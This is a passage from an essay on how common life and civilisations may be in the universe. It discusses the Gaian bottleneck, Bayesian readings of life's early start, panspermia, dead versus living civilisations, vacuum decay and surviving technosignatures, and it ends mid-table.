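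Earth has a geological thermostat that counteracts both tendencies. When the planet warms, rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. But this requires exposed land, and Chopra and Lineweaver cite an estimate that land covered only 2–3% of Earth even 2.5 billion years ago. They therefore suspect the thermostat barely worked in the first billion years, when planets need it most. On their account, life survives only if it evolves quickly enough to regulate greenhouse gases itself. They call this the Gaian bottleneck, after the hypothesis that living things help keep Earth habitable.

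They don't estimate how many planets get through. Suppose life starts on a million planets and one in a thousand gets through, leaving 1,000 worlds where life can last for billions of years. The frontier would also find some young planets where life hasn't died out yet. If planets formed at a steady rate over ten billion years, and doomed life typically lasts half a billion, there would be about 50,000 of these. Most living worlds would then be young and on their way to extinction. The actual number of young living planets would be smaller, because star formation has slowed and the frontier may take billions of years to arrive. Nearly all the other planets would be ruined, with at most microbial fossils.

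The instability is plausible, but the evidence that life has to correct it comes mainly from comparing Earth with Venus and Mars. We can't infer from Earth how often planets stay habitable, because we could only have evolved on one that did. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* reports that the bottleneck appears in simulations, where life on some model planets either dies out quickly or survives indefinitely. The planet's chemistry strongly affects life's long-term prospects, so the share of planets that get through the bottleneck may depend as much on what they are made of as on how fast life evolves.

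Even a severe bottleneck has a limited effect on the estimate. If life survives long-term on only one in a thousand of the planets where it starts, a territory with a trillion habitable planets should still contain a world with long-lasting life, provided life starts on at least one in a billion of them.

### What life's early start on Earth tells us

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023) dates the oldest generally accepted evidence of life, left by microbes, to 3.48 billion years ago. More disputed evidence is several hundred million years older. This early start may suggest that life begins easily wherever conditions are right, but it does not prove it.

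But we could not have observed a late start to life on Earth. If intelligence usually takes about 3.7 billion years to evolve from the first life, and Earth will stop supporting complex life in 0.9 billion years, then life had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for anyone to evolve in time to study it.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) calculated how much evidence is left after allowing for this. Let *T* be the time for which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* the time between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life. Life began at some point within *t*, so our estimate of how long intelligence took to evolve is uncertain by up to *t*.

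- If life starts quickly and intelligence evolves slowly, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in T. The chance of a match with Earth's record is *t*/T.
- If both are slow, the two waiting times can be any pair that adds up to less than T. The chance of a match is 2*t*²/T².

Dividing one by the other gives

odds in favour of a fast start = T / (2*t*)

These are minimum odds, because they rise if intelligence evolves faster. They depend heavily on which evidence of early life we accept:

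| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia, undisputed | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures in Greenland rock | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal, disputed | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic date for the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last row is from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025). The last universal common ancestor is the most recent organism that everything now alive descends from. Biologists estimated its age from how far copies of certain genes have diverged, and calibrated the estimate with fossils. With this date, the odds in favour of rapid abiogenesis stay above 10 to 1, the usual threshold for strong evidence, however long Earth remains habitable.

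Kipping warns that the date may be wrong. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) describes a puzzle the date raises. The ancestor seems to have resembled modern bacteria, with a complex metabolism and an early immune system, and to have lived among other microbes. Life would have needed to evolve all this within about 200 million years of the first oceans, so either early evolution was remarkably fast or the genetic clock is wrong.

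The result also applies only to planets like the early Earth, which may be rare, and it concerns life, not intelligence. The 2020 analysis slightly favours intelligence being rare, at odds of 3 to 2, which fits a universe where life stays simple on most worlds that have it.

### Why life could still be extremely rare

Odds of 13 to 1 are a large update for someone who starts out undecided between fast and slow. But "slow" covers everything from life on one planet in a hundred to one in 10¹⁰⁰, and Earth's record can't distinguish between these. If life hardly ever starts, then on the few planets where it does, it is about equally likely to start at any time that leaves long enough for later evolution. An early start on those planets would be just as likely if life were a trillion times rarer.

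Brewer and colleagues show that several competing formulas for this problem are compatible and differ only in which facts they treat as known. In their simplified version, life starts half a billion years into a ten-billion-year window. The best-fitting rate for life's origin makes this date only about seven times as likely as a vanishingly small rate does. They conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out pessimistic views. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had also found that the answer depends mostly on what we believed beforehand.

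Before any update, the very wide bell curve that Sandberg and colleagues used for the origin of life gives about a 40% chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in a trillion. In that case, our traveller should expect less than one living world in a million galaxies. Odds of 2.8 to 1 for a fast start reduce that 40% chance to about 21%, and odds of 13 to 1 reduce it to about 6%. Someone who began with a 99% chance that life is this rare would still put it at about 88% after the larger update.

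Sandberg and colleagues lowered their estimate of how common life is because we see no settlers, but they assumed that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand worlds with life. If intelligence is much rarer than that, as the hard-steps model implies, microbes could be almost everywhere and we would still see no settlers.

Chemistry doesn't yet settle the question either. Endres compares the information in a simple cell with the rate at which a primordial soup could supply it. He estimates that the cell contains about a billion bits, mostly in its network of chemical reactions, so assembling it in 500 million years would take about two bits a year. The soup could supply up to 100 bits a second if every useful molecule contributed before it broke down. Endres sees formidable barriers here, but on these figures they would prevent a cell from forming in that time only if less than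 about a billionth of the supply were usable, and nobody knows the real fraction. The billion-bit estimate also comes from a computer model of a modern bacterium, and the first thing able to evolve was presumably much simpler.

*Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* (2026) argues that comets were an unlikely source of one ingredient for life, hydrogen cyanide, because it would rarely have survived the impact in useful amounts. The paper uses an estimate from earlier statistical work that life starts on a suitable planet between once in a million years and once in a trillion years. Even at the slowest rate, life would start on about one suitable planet in 200 within five billion years, and our traveller would find billions of living worlds. But Earth's record fits much lower rates equally well, so the slowest rate in that range isn't a true lower limit.

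### Does our existence set a minimum?

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) try to set a lower limit by counting humanity as an observation. They follow Daniel Whitmire, who rejects the view that our existence tells us nothing about how common life is. If a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by asking how likely that run was before the tosses. Whitmire thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way.

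If a theory predicts an average of *n* technological civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*n*). That chance falls below 5% when *n* is less than 0.051, so Baak and Snoek reject theories that predict fewer. When they apply this limit to their own version of Sandberg and colleagues' estimate, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 26% to 2.4%.

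The coin comparison is meant to answer the selection effect but leaves it out. People can see a coin land tails, but a planet where life fails to start has no observers to notice the failure. The universe is also probably much larger than the part we can see, so observers could exist somewhere even if almost every region of that size had none.

Even if we accept the limit, it is too weak to imply that our traveller would find a living world. The observable universe has about 2 × 10²² stars by their count, and so perhaps 2 × 10²⁰ habitable planets. If every living world produced a civilisation, an average of 0.051 living worlds among all those planets would satisfy the limit. At that rate, the expected number in a territory with a trillion habitable planets is less than one billionth. If only one living world in a million ever has a civilisation, the expected number rises to about 0.0003.

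### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024) argue in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that life probably starts on either nearly all suitable planets or almost none. A moderate share, which we might guess without better evidence, is the least likely outcome. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. For it to dissolve in half, the conditions in the beakers, which differ only slightly, would have to lie right around the point where it starts to dissolve.

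They reach the same result from births and deaths. Let *r* be the rate at which life starts on empty planets divided by the rate at which it dies out on living ones. When the two processes balance, the share of suitable planets with life is

F = *r* / (1 + *r*)

If *r* could be anything from a trillionth to a trillion, with every factor of ten equally likely, F has only about a one in six chance of being between 1% and 99%. A wider range for *r* makes a value in between even less likely. Kipping and Lewis think our observations rule out a universe crowded with technology but allow one crowded with microbes.

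Even if very few suitable planets have life, there can be a great many living worlds. If the share is one in a million, our traveller would find a million of them, though an astronomer could examine thousands of suitable planets and find no life. The traveller would find none only if the share were far lower, which can't be ruled out because nobody knows how low *r* could be.

The beaker argument is weaker if planets differ in ways that affect whether they have life. If life needed a particular mix of land, water and minerals that one planet in a thousand has, it could be nearly certain on those planets and absent from the rest. The birth-and-death version also assumes that life can start again where it died out. If the Gaian bottleneck is real, many planets become uninhabitable when their life dies, and F falls below the formula's value.

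### If life travels between worlds

The estimates so far treat each planet separately. Panspermia, the transfer of life between worlds, would make living worlds cluster. An impact can throw rock containing microbes off a living planet, and some of it may land on another planet. Turchin argues that if this works between stars, one origin of life could seed much of a galaxy within a few billion years.

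Suppose each galaxy has a million habitable planets and life starts on one habitable planet in a trillion. Our traveller would then expect one origin of life in a million galaxies. If life spreads throughout a galaxy, the average number of living worlds in those million galaxies rises from one to as many as a million, but the chance of finding any stays at 63%. The traveller would typically cross hundreds of thousands of lifeless galaxies and then perhaps find one full of related life. If life instead started on one planet in a million, 63% of the galaxies would be full of life and the rest would have none.

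Life can move between planets in the same system much more easily than between stars. Kipping estimates that an interstellar object hits Earth about once every 200 million years, which is roughly the time between the first oceans and the last universal common ancestor. Almost every such object would have had to carry life for one to be a likely source of life on Earth. Turchin cites a much higher estimate, in which about 400 objects 100 metres in radius could have struck Earth before life began. Even then, about one in 400 would have to deliver living microbes after millions of years in space. A civilisation could also send microbes on purpose, as Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973.

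Turchin nevertheless thinks we probably live in a region where natural panspermia works, because such a region could have ten billion times as many living planets per galaxy as one where it doesn't, and therefore far more observers. This argument relies on the self-indication assumption, or on a multiverse large enough to contain both kinds of region. It fails if regions where panspermia works are rarer than one in ten billion. The same reasoning also favours regions where life starts easily on every planet, so it supports galaxies with many living planets more than it supports panspermia.

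### Candidates on Mars and K2-18b

Spiegel and Turner note that a single case of life that arose independently would be much stronger evidence than life's early appearance on Earth. Neither of the two best-known candidates has yet been confirmed as life.

In 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a mudstone in Jezero Crater, which held a lake more than three billion years ago. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots with the iron minerals vivianite and greigite, which microbes can produce on Earth. The rover's scientists published their analysis in September 2025 and called the spots a potential biosignature, because chemistry without life might also produce them. Laboratories on Earth could investigate their origin much more thoroughly, but the sample is still on Mars and no mission is on its way to collect it.

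In April 2025 astronomers led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a closely related gas in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet 124 light-years away. On Earth, both gases come mainly from living things. Other teams reanalysed the observations and found no statistically significant evidence of either gas.

Fossil microbes on Mars would fit the Gaian bottleneck. Chopra and Lineweaver say that living Martian microbes with a separate origin would count against it, and against the idea that life rarely starts. But Mars and Earth have exchanged rocks throughout their history, so microbes on one could be related to those on the other. Life on K2-18b would be much less likely to share our ancestry, so confirming it would be stronger evidence that life starts easily.

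## Would it find more dead civilisations than living ones?

If an expanding civilisation found any others, it would almost certainly find more dead ones than living ones. It can meet a living civilisation only by arriving during that civilisation's lifetime, whereas the number of dead ones grows as long as civilisations keep arising and failing. How many there are of either kind depends on how many civilisations stay at home for each one that spreads.

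### How the dead accumulate

Suppose that P civilisations arise each year for T years, and that each lasts L years. In total PT have arisen, and the latest PL are still alive, so

dead ÷ living = (PT − PL) / PL = T/L − 1

or roughly T/L if lifetimes are short. The birth rate cancels, so the ratio is the same in a crowded galaxy as in an almost empty one. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, draws the practical conclusion that if T is much longer than L, astronomers might do better to search for artefacts.

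Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, describes a galaxy in which four civilisations appear within 40 million years and each lasts two million. A visitor who arrives at a random moment has about a one in five chance of finding one alive. Over ten billion years the same rate would produce a thousand civilisations, most of which would never overlap in time with another.

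Births may not be steady. In the grabby aliens model, the number of civilisations that have arisen by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. Those that arose more than L years ago are dead, so the share still alive at time T is

living share = 1 − (1 − L/T)ⁿ ≈ nL/T

This is about *n* times the share for steady births, because more of the births are recent. If births have slowed, the living share is lower than L/T. In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated the Galaxy and found that the number of civilisations peaked more than five billion years ago, about 13,000 light-years from the centre, and has fallen since.

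With T at 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, the formulas give:

| Typical lifetime | Dead per living civilisation, steady births | Dead per living civilisation, *n* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 2.8 million | 460,000 |
| 1 million years | 13,800 | 2,300 |
| 100 million years | 137 | 22 |
| 1.5 billion years | 8 | 1 |

The dead therefore outnumber the living unless civilisations typically last more than a billion years. Most calculations assume that civilisations have similar lifetimes, but Prantzos notes that they may not. If 99% of civilisations last a million years and 1% never die, the survivors will make up nearly all of the living, but the dead will still outnumber them by about a hundred to one.

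Dead and living civilisations would be about equally common only if a large share of civilisations survived indefinitely. In one scenario in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008), a simulated galaxy has 80,000 planets with life and 729 civilisations, of which 367 destroy themselves and 361 become advanced. These numbers are close because the odds of self-destruction are roughly even, but the dead would come to outnumber the living if the advanced civilisations also died eventually.

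### How many would one territory hold?

Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of civilisations that arise for each one that expands. In their model, expanding civilisations eventually take all of space, so every civilisation that stayed at home ends up inside an expanding civilisation's territory. On average, each territory contains R − 1 of them.

As an illustration, take R = 1,000, a lifetime of one million years, *n* = 6 and T = 13.8 billion years. An average territory then contains 999 civilisations that never spread. The number still alive when the frontier arrives is

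999 × 6 × 1 million / 13.8 billion ≈ 0.4

so the expanding civilisation finds about a thousand former civilisations and has roughly a one in three chance of meeting at least one living one. The frontier would reach many of these worlds billions of years from now, which makes T longer and the living fewer still.

Hanson and colleagues expect a territory to cover between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A thousand dead civilisations in that territory would mean one for every 100 to 30,000 galaxies, many of which are small, so an expanding civilisation could cross our whole Galaxy and find none.

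Hanson and colleagues also calculate how large R must be before we should expect even one other civilisation in various places. These are their figures for *n* = 6:

| Where the other civilisation is | R needed if frontiers move at nearly the speed of light | R needed at half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, if it was active when the light now reaching us set out | over 1,000 | over 250 |
| In our Galaxy, at any time in the past | over 10,000 | over 1,250 |
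| In our Galaxy, and active now | over 10 million | over 2.5 million |

The first and last rows assume that civilisations last a million years. If they last a tenth as long, R must be ten times larger. The middle row doesn't depend on lifetime, because it includes dead civilisations. The jump from the middle row to the last one is again the ratio of dead to living civilisations. For each civilisation active in the Galaxy now, there should have been thousands in the Galaxy's past.

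Nobody knows R. In a Twitter poll about humanity's chances, run by a grabby aliens co-author, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. In the best-fitting world from the Center on Long-Term Risk's extension of the model, R is 40, so an average territory contains 39 civilisations that didn't expand. In another of its example worlds, 90% of civilisations expand, and only about one territory in nine would contain a dead or quiet one.

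Anthropic reasoning can push R much higher, as in Grace's argument from the self-indication assumption. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) examines a different argument with a similar result. Civilisations that spread and last would have enormous populations, so if they were common, we should expect to be living in one. We are not, which suggests that they are rare. The argument depends on counting ourselves in the same group as those settlers, which is disputed. Gerig and colleagues conclude that it has some force but leaves humanity better prospects than the traditional doomsday argument does, at least if young civilisations face few threats.

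R includes civilisations that live contentedly at home as well as those that die out, so to estimate the number of ruins we also need to know how long civilisations last.

### Does the silence tell us how long civilisations last?

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, derive a ceiling of about 5,000 years. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces exactly one technological civilisation during the five billion years for which it supports life. The number alive at any time is then

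N = 1 million × L / 5 billion = L / 5,000

They take the absence of contact to mean that N is no more than one, which gives L ≤ 5,000 years. This is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, and they stress that it isn't a prediction.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million Earth-like planets plausible, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a hundred produces technology, a million planets give a ceiling of 500,000 years. If their main case were right, a new civilisation would arise every 5,000 years, and after five billion years a traveller exploring the Galaxy would find about a million dead civilisations and one living one.

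Silence is weak evidence that N ≤ 1, because several civilisations could share the Galaxy without noticing one another. Rahvar and Rouhani accept this. They estimate that two civilisations would need to last about 100,000 years or more to make contact, so lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years also fit the silence. They argue that longer lifetimes are hard to reconcile with decades of failed radio searches, since signals sent from anywhere in the Galaxy during the past 100,000 years could be arriving now. But by Gray's tally, those searches are far from complete.

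*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining many combinations of assumptions. Contact may be unlikely even if civilisations explore space for 10,000 years on average. But contact should have happened in every scenario where life takes less than about a billion years on average to reach the space age, or where no stage of its evolution carries at least a moderate risk of extinction. The lack of contact therefore requires both slow evolution and some risk of extinction, but the extinctions could happen long before there is a civilisation to leave ruins.

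Cai and colleagues made self-destruction an explicit part of their simulation. They advanced the Galaxy in steps of a million years and gave each civilisation a fixed chance of destroying itself in each step. These are the peak numbers of living civilisations when intelligence takes three billion years to evolve:

| Chance of self-destruction per million years | Peak number alive in the Galaxy |
|---|---|
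| 0 | 4.6–5.4 million |
| 50% | 2,200–2,900 |
| 99% | 30–40 |

If each run produces about the same number of civilisations, the first two rows imply roughly two thousand dead civilisations for every living one. Changing how easily life starts by a factor of a million had much less effect than changing the chance of self-destruction. Cai and colleagues call a 99% chance of self-destruction an extreme case and doubt that the true value is that high, though they don't try to estimate it.

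Yet 99% per million years is a low risk by the standards of a human lifetime. If the risk is spread evenly, it is about one in 220,000 a year, and a civilisation facing it would last more than 200,000 years on average. A civilisation with an average lifetime of 5,000 years has a one in 5,000 chance of ending each year, and practically no chance of surviving a single step of the simulation. Technological society on Earth is about 200 years old, too short a record to rule out either figure.

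Survivors also tend to be young when the risk is high. With a 10% chance of self-destruction per million years, every civilisation in the simulation is less than 60 million years old, and most are under ten million. At 0.1%, some reach 2.5 billion years. An expanding civilisation would rarely meet an ancient one unless the risk were very low or fell sharply once a civilisation had survived for a while. The simulation doesn't allow for such a fall.

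### Collapse without extinction

A civilisation can also lose its technology and rebuild it. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, modelled this for ten imagined futures of humanity, each 1,000 years long. Each simulated year, a society improves its technology and uses up some of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades, recovers part of its original resources and starts again.

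The bleakest result comes from a future called Living with the Land, in which a society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so its stock lasts 240 years. After the collapse, the society is dormant for 100 years and recovers a tenth of its original stock, which lasts only 24 years before the next collapse. About six such cycles fit into the rest of the 1,000 years, so the society is active for roughly 380 years in total. Blanco and colleagues call the fraction of time it is active, here 0.38, the duty cycle.

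Blanco and colleagues ran each of the ten futures 200 times, with small random changes to most of its parameters. Seven collapsed in every run, and the most fragile, an authoritarian state short of resources, collapsed about ten times per run. Two never collapsed, but only because the researchers had given them abundant resources that never run out and no random disasters. The remaining one avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. How fast a society used its resources and how much it recovered after a collapse generally mattered more than the rate of outside disasters.

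Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit the stories behind the scenarios rather than historical data, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate of how often civilisations collapse. Every collapsed society in the model also recovers, so the model can't be used to estimate how many die for good.

A civilisation without working technology isn't necessarily dead. If the 0.4 living civilisations in the earlier illustration had duty cycles of 0.38, meaning they had working technology 38% of the time, about 0.15 would be active when the frontier arrived and the rest would be dormant. An expedition that scanned only for radio signals or industrial gases would count the dormant ones as ruins, though their inhabitants might still be alive.

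Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent activity could help explain why we detect no other civilisations, but by their own numbers the effect is small. A duty cycle of 0.38 reduces the number of active civilisations by less than a factor of three, while plausible lifetimes differ by factors of thousands.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues that rapid growth can't continue for long, so civilisations that depend on it either slow down or collapse. Those that slow down might still be alive but not have reached Earth. Those that collapse would leave what the paper calls a "graveyard civilization", which we might one day detect. The number of living civilisations could depend more on the share that slow down than on what happens to the rest, because only those that slow down are likely to last for millions of years.

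Counting dead worlds instead of dead civilisations could change the answer again. An expanding civilisation that fails after settling a galaxy might leave billions of abandoned settlements, far more than all the quiet civilisations in a territory. The grabby aliens model excludes this by assuming that expanding civilisations never die out.

### Natural disasters usually leave a living planet

What the frontier finds on a ruined world also depends on what ruined it:

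| Cause | What is left |
|---|---|
| Gamma-ray burst | Life in the sea and underground, and the remains of any civilisation |
| Ageing star or an exceptionally large impact | A sterile planet |
| War, disease or exhausted resources | Usually a living planet with ruins |
| Vacuum decay | Nothing that a traveller could visit |

Gamma-ray bursts are brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars. *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* proposed that each burst causes mass extinctions throughout a galaxy, and that the gaps between bursts have only recently become long enough for intelligence to evolve. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (2014) estimated that bursts threaten life in much of the Milky Way and could help explain the Fermi paradox.

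Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, accept the estimated rate of bursts but not the conclusion. The radiation reaches only half the planet, and a few metres of water stop it. Most of the harm comes later, when nitrogen compounds formed in the upper atmosphere destroy ozone. A strong burst would remove about 91% of the ozone and expose the surface to intense ultraviolet light for up to a decade.

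This would kill many plants and animals that live on land in daylight, but water and soil would protect the rest. Our own ancestors lived in the sea until about 350 million years ago and were later nocturnal for most of the age of the dinosaurs. Sade and colleagues calculate that our ancestors were vulnerable for only 100 to 200 million of the past 540 million years. They also think that if a burst had wiped out our ancestors, other lineages could have caught up within about 100 million years. Bursts would therefore hold back complex land life only where they are most frequent, in the inner Galaxy. By the more cautious of their two estimates, the high-risk zone extends about 4,000 light-years from the centre, and we are about 28,000 light-years out.

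If most civilisations die within a million years, bursts are also too rare to be the main cause. At the rate Sade and colleagues use for our part of the Galaxy, a civilisation that lasted a million years would have about a one in 600 chance of experiencing a strong burst.

Sterilising a whole planet is much harder than causing a mass extinction. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) concluded that killing all tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme heat, cold and radiation, would require boiling the oceans. On Earth, this would take about 6 × 10²⁶ joules, or roughly a million years of humanity's present energy use. A supernova would have to explode within about 0.13 light-years, far closer than the nearest star. An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and only 19 known asteroids are that heavy. They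 estimate that such an impact happens to an Earth-like planet at most once in 100 trillion years.

These figures cover only direct heating. A smaller event could set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Sloan and colleagues think this would lower the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred, but that such events would still be very rare. The figures also leave out the climate instability that Chopra and Lineweaver describe on young planets. For a planet that has already kept life for billions of years, the main threat is its own star, which eventually grows bright enough to boil the oceans.

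Most civilisations that destroy themselves should therefore leave behind a living planet. An expanding civilisation might find forests growing over the ruins, or even a second intelligent species that evolved after the first had gone. If it arrives a few billion years later, the star may have sterilised the planet, and it will be much harder to work out what killed the original civilisation.

### A catastrophe that leaves no ruins

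Vacuum decay would destroy far more than a planet. In quantum field theory, particles are disturbances in fields that fill all of space, and the vacuum is the state of those fields when nothing disturbs them. This may not be their lowest possible energy state, in which case a small region could drop into a lower one, and a bubble of the new state would then grow at almost the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the effective laws of physics would be different, and nothing made of ordinary matter would survive.

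*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed physicists on whether our vacuum can decay and received 20 replies. The average probability was 45.6%, but the answers fell into three groups of similar size: 10% or less, exactly 50%, and 70% or more. The current theory of particle physics predicts that decay is possible, and the groups differ mainly in how far they trust that theory at energies nobody has tested.

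Stone and colleagues also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay, if the vacuum allows it. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance, and several of them argued that the early universe, or natural events since, would already have triggered it. Five put the chance at 90% or more, on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything physics permits. An average is not very informative when opinion is this divided, and the reported average of 18.8% doesn't fit these answers, since five answers of 90% would alone bring the average of all 20 to 22.5%.

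A civilisation that triggered vacuum decay would leave no trace, and travellers could never visit the site, so counting ruins will always miss deaths of this kind. Hanson and colleagues mention vacuum decay as an extreme case of an expanding civilisation, with a frontier that moves at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

Our own survival is poor evidence that catastrophes that destroy civilisations are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction so far. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years, any surviving observers would find their own region intact.

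They try to avoid this problem by using the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were often destroyed, few would last that long, and nearly all observers should live on planets that formed much earlier. Because Earth formed so late, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once per billion years.

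*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the argument works only if a catastrophe can make a region uninhabitable before its planets have formed. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to attack existing planets than to wait for new ones. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets of the same age are equally likely to have survived, so we can learn nothing about the risk from Earth's late formation. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which destroys a region's future planets along with its present ones. But the estimate still treats us as typical observers, and it assumes a constant natural rate, so it can't put a limit on the risk from a danger that begins when civilisations acquire the necessary technology.

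Cosmic expansion puts distant regions beyond the reach of even a bubble moving at the speed of light. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) considers whether a civilisation could therefore survive the decay by spreading out. It could if its parts were too far apart for any single bubble to reach them all, but a bubble that arrived early in the civilisation's expansion would probably destroy everything. A bubble moving at exactly the speed of light would give no warning. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) calculates that if friction with surrounding matter slowed the wall of a bubble that formed a million light-years away by one kilometre a second, particles from the bubble could arrive about three years before the wall did.

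## What would be left of a ruined world, and what would finding one mean?

Most civilisations that destroy themselves should leave a living planet behind, but weather, decay and the movement of the crust would gradually remove what they had built on it. Schmidt and Frank (2018) say in *The Silurian Hypothesis* that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from a civilisation that existed on Earth more than about four million years ago. If civilisations have died out at a steady rate for ten billion years, only about one ruin in 2,500 is less than four million years old. An expedition could easily explore a ruined world and conclude that intelligence had never evolved there.

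### Traces in rock

Schmidt and Frank asked how we would know if another species had built an industrial civilisation on Earth long before us, though they strongly doubt that one did. Buildings and bones would be little help. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is only 1.8 million years old. The ocean floor has no sediment older than about 170 million years, because old crust sinks back into the planet. We have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons, so a species that existed for as short a time as ours has might leave none.

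Chemical traces last longer. Humans have released over half a trillion tonnes of carbon from coal, oil and gas, and this carbon contains unusually little of the isotope carbon-13. Future sediments will record the resulting drop in carbon-13, along with warming, extra metals and nitrogen, and the disappearance of many species. But deep-sea mud builds up by at most a few centimetres every thousand years, so our whole industrial age will probably form a layer only a few centimetres thick.

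Natural events can leave layers very similar to the one we are leaving. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon low in carbon-13 warmed the planet by 5–7°C. Metal levels rose, and 30–50% of the species groups in one family of seabed organisms died out. Nearly all of these changes resemble the ones we are causing in direction and size, yet volcanic activity may explain them. Today's changes seem much faster, but burrowing animals and gaps in the sediment blur the record so much that geologists may not be able to tell whether an ancient change took centuries or millennia.

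Plastics and other synthetic chemicals would be more distinctive, if they survive that long. Plutonium-244 would also be more distinctive, if a nuclear war left enough of it, because it has no known natural source except exploding stars. Its half-life is 81 million years, so 62% would remain after 56 million years and 3% after 400 million.

Schmidt and Frank point out that the unmistakable markers, such as plastics, depend on choices that another species might not make, while those that other industrial species would be more likely to share, such as carbon from fossil fuels, also occur naturally. A civilisation must become less wasteful to last, so one that survived for a million years might leave a layer no more striking than one that collapsed after 300 years.

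### Moons, asteroids and interstellar dust

A civilisation that had travelled into space would leave better evidence away from its home planet than on it. Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, considers where traces of a vanished species could survive in our own Solar System. Wind and dust wear down exposed objects on Mars, and the surfaces of icy moons are too young to preserve anything very old. On airless moons and asteroids, small meteorites slowly break up whatever lies in the open. Free-floating objects in the inner Solar System eventually collide with something or drift out of their orbits. The best places to look are underground on Mars, the Moon and asteroids, or in the outer Solar System.

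| Where | What survives | For roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of a planet like Earth | Exposed stone and metal | Centuries to millennia, or tens of thousands of years for something like the Great Pyramids |
| Rock of a planet like Earth | A thin chemical layer | Up to hundreds of millions of years |
| Surface of an airless moon | Exposed objects | Millions of years or more, depending on size and toughness |
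| Below the surface of an airless moon | Buried structures | Possibly billions of years, unless a large impact destroys them |
| Interstellar space | Tough grains of dust | 100 million to a billion years |

The oldest recognisable ruins should therefore come from civilisations that built on other worlds. Travellers who judged all dead civilisations by these ruins would overestimate how far most of them had got.

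Some debris might reach other planetary systems. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, develop a suggestion from the 1990s that spacecraft and orbiting structures shed dust, some of which escapes into interstellar space. Hot gas would erode a grain 0.3 micrometres in radius within about 30 million years, but most of the Galaxy's gas is cooler, and a tough grain could last hundreds of millions of years in it. Gas moving at ten kilometres a second could carry the grain up to 3,300 light-years in 100 million years. A small share of such grains would land on the Moon slowly enough to survive at least in part, and the Moon has been collecting dust for about four billion years.

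Nobody has found an artificial grain in lunar soil. Pinault and colleagues calculate that if a cubic metre of the soil contained none, we could rule out Sun-like stars typically dispersing more than a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial dust. That is about the mass of Mars, so the limit is weak. If the limit is an average over all Sun-like stars and one in 20 had a civilisation, each civilisation would have to grind up as much material as our four inner planets contain before we could expect to notice. We would learn far more from finding a grain than from finding none, but we could not tell which star it came from, because a grain this small loses its original direction of travel within a few hundred light-years.

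### Watching a civilisation die

In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James worked out what astronomers might see if a civilisation destroyed itself.

| Cause | Possible signs | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
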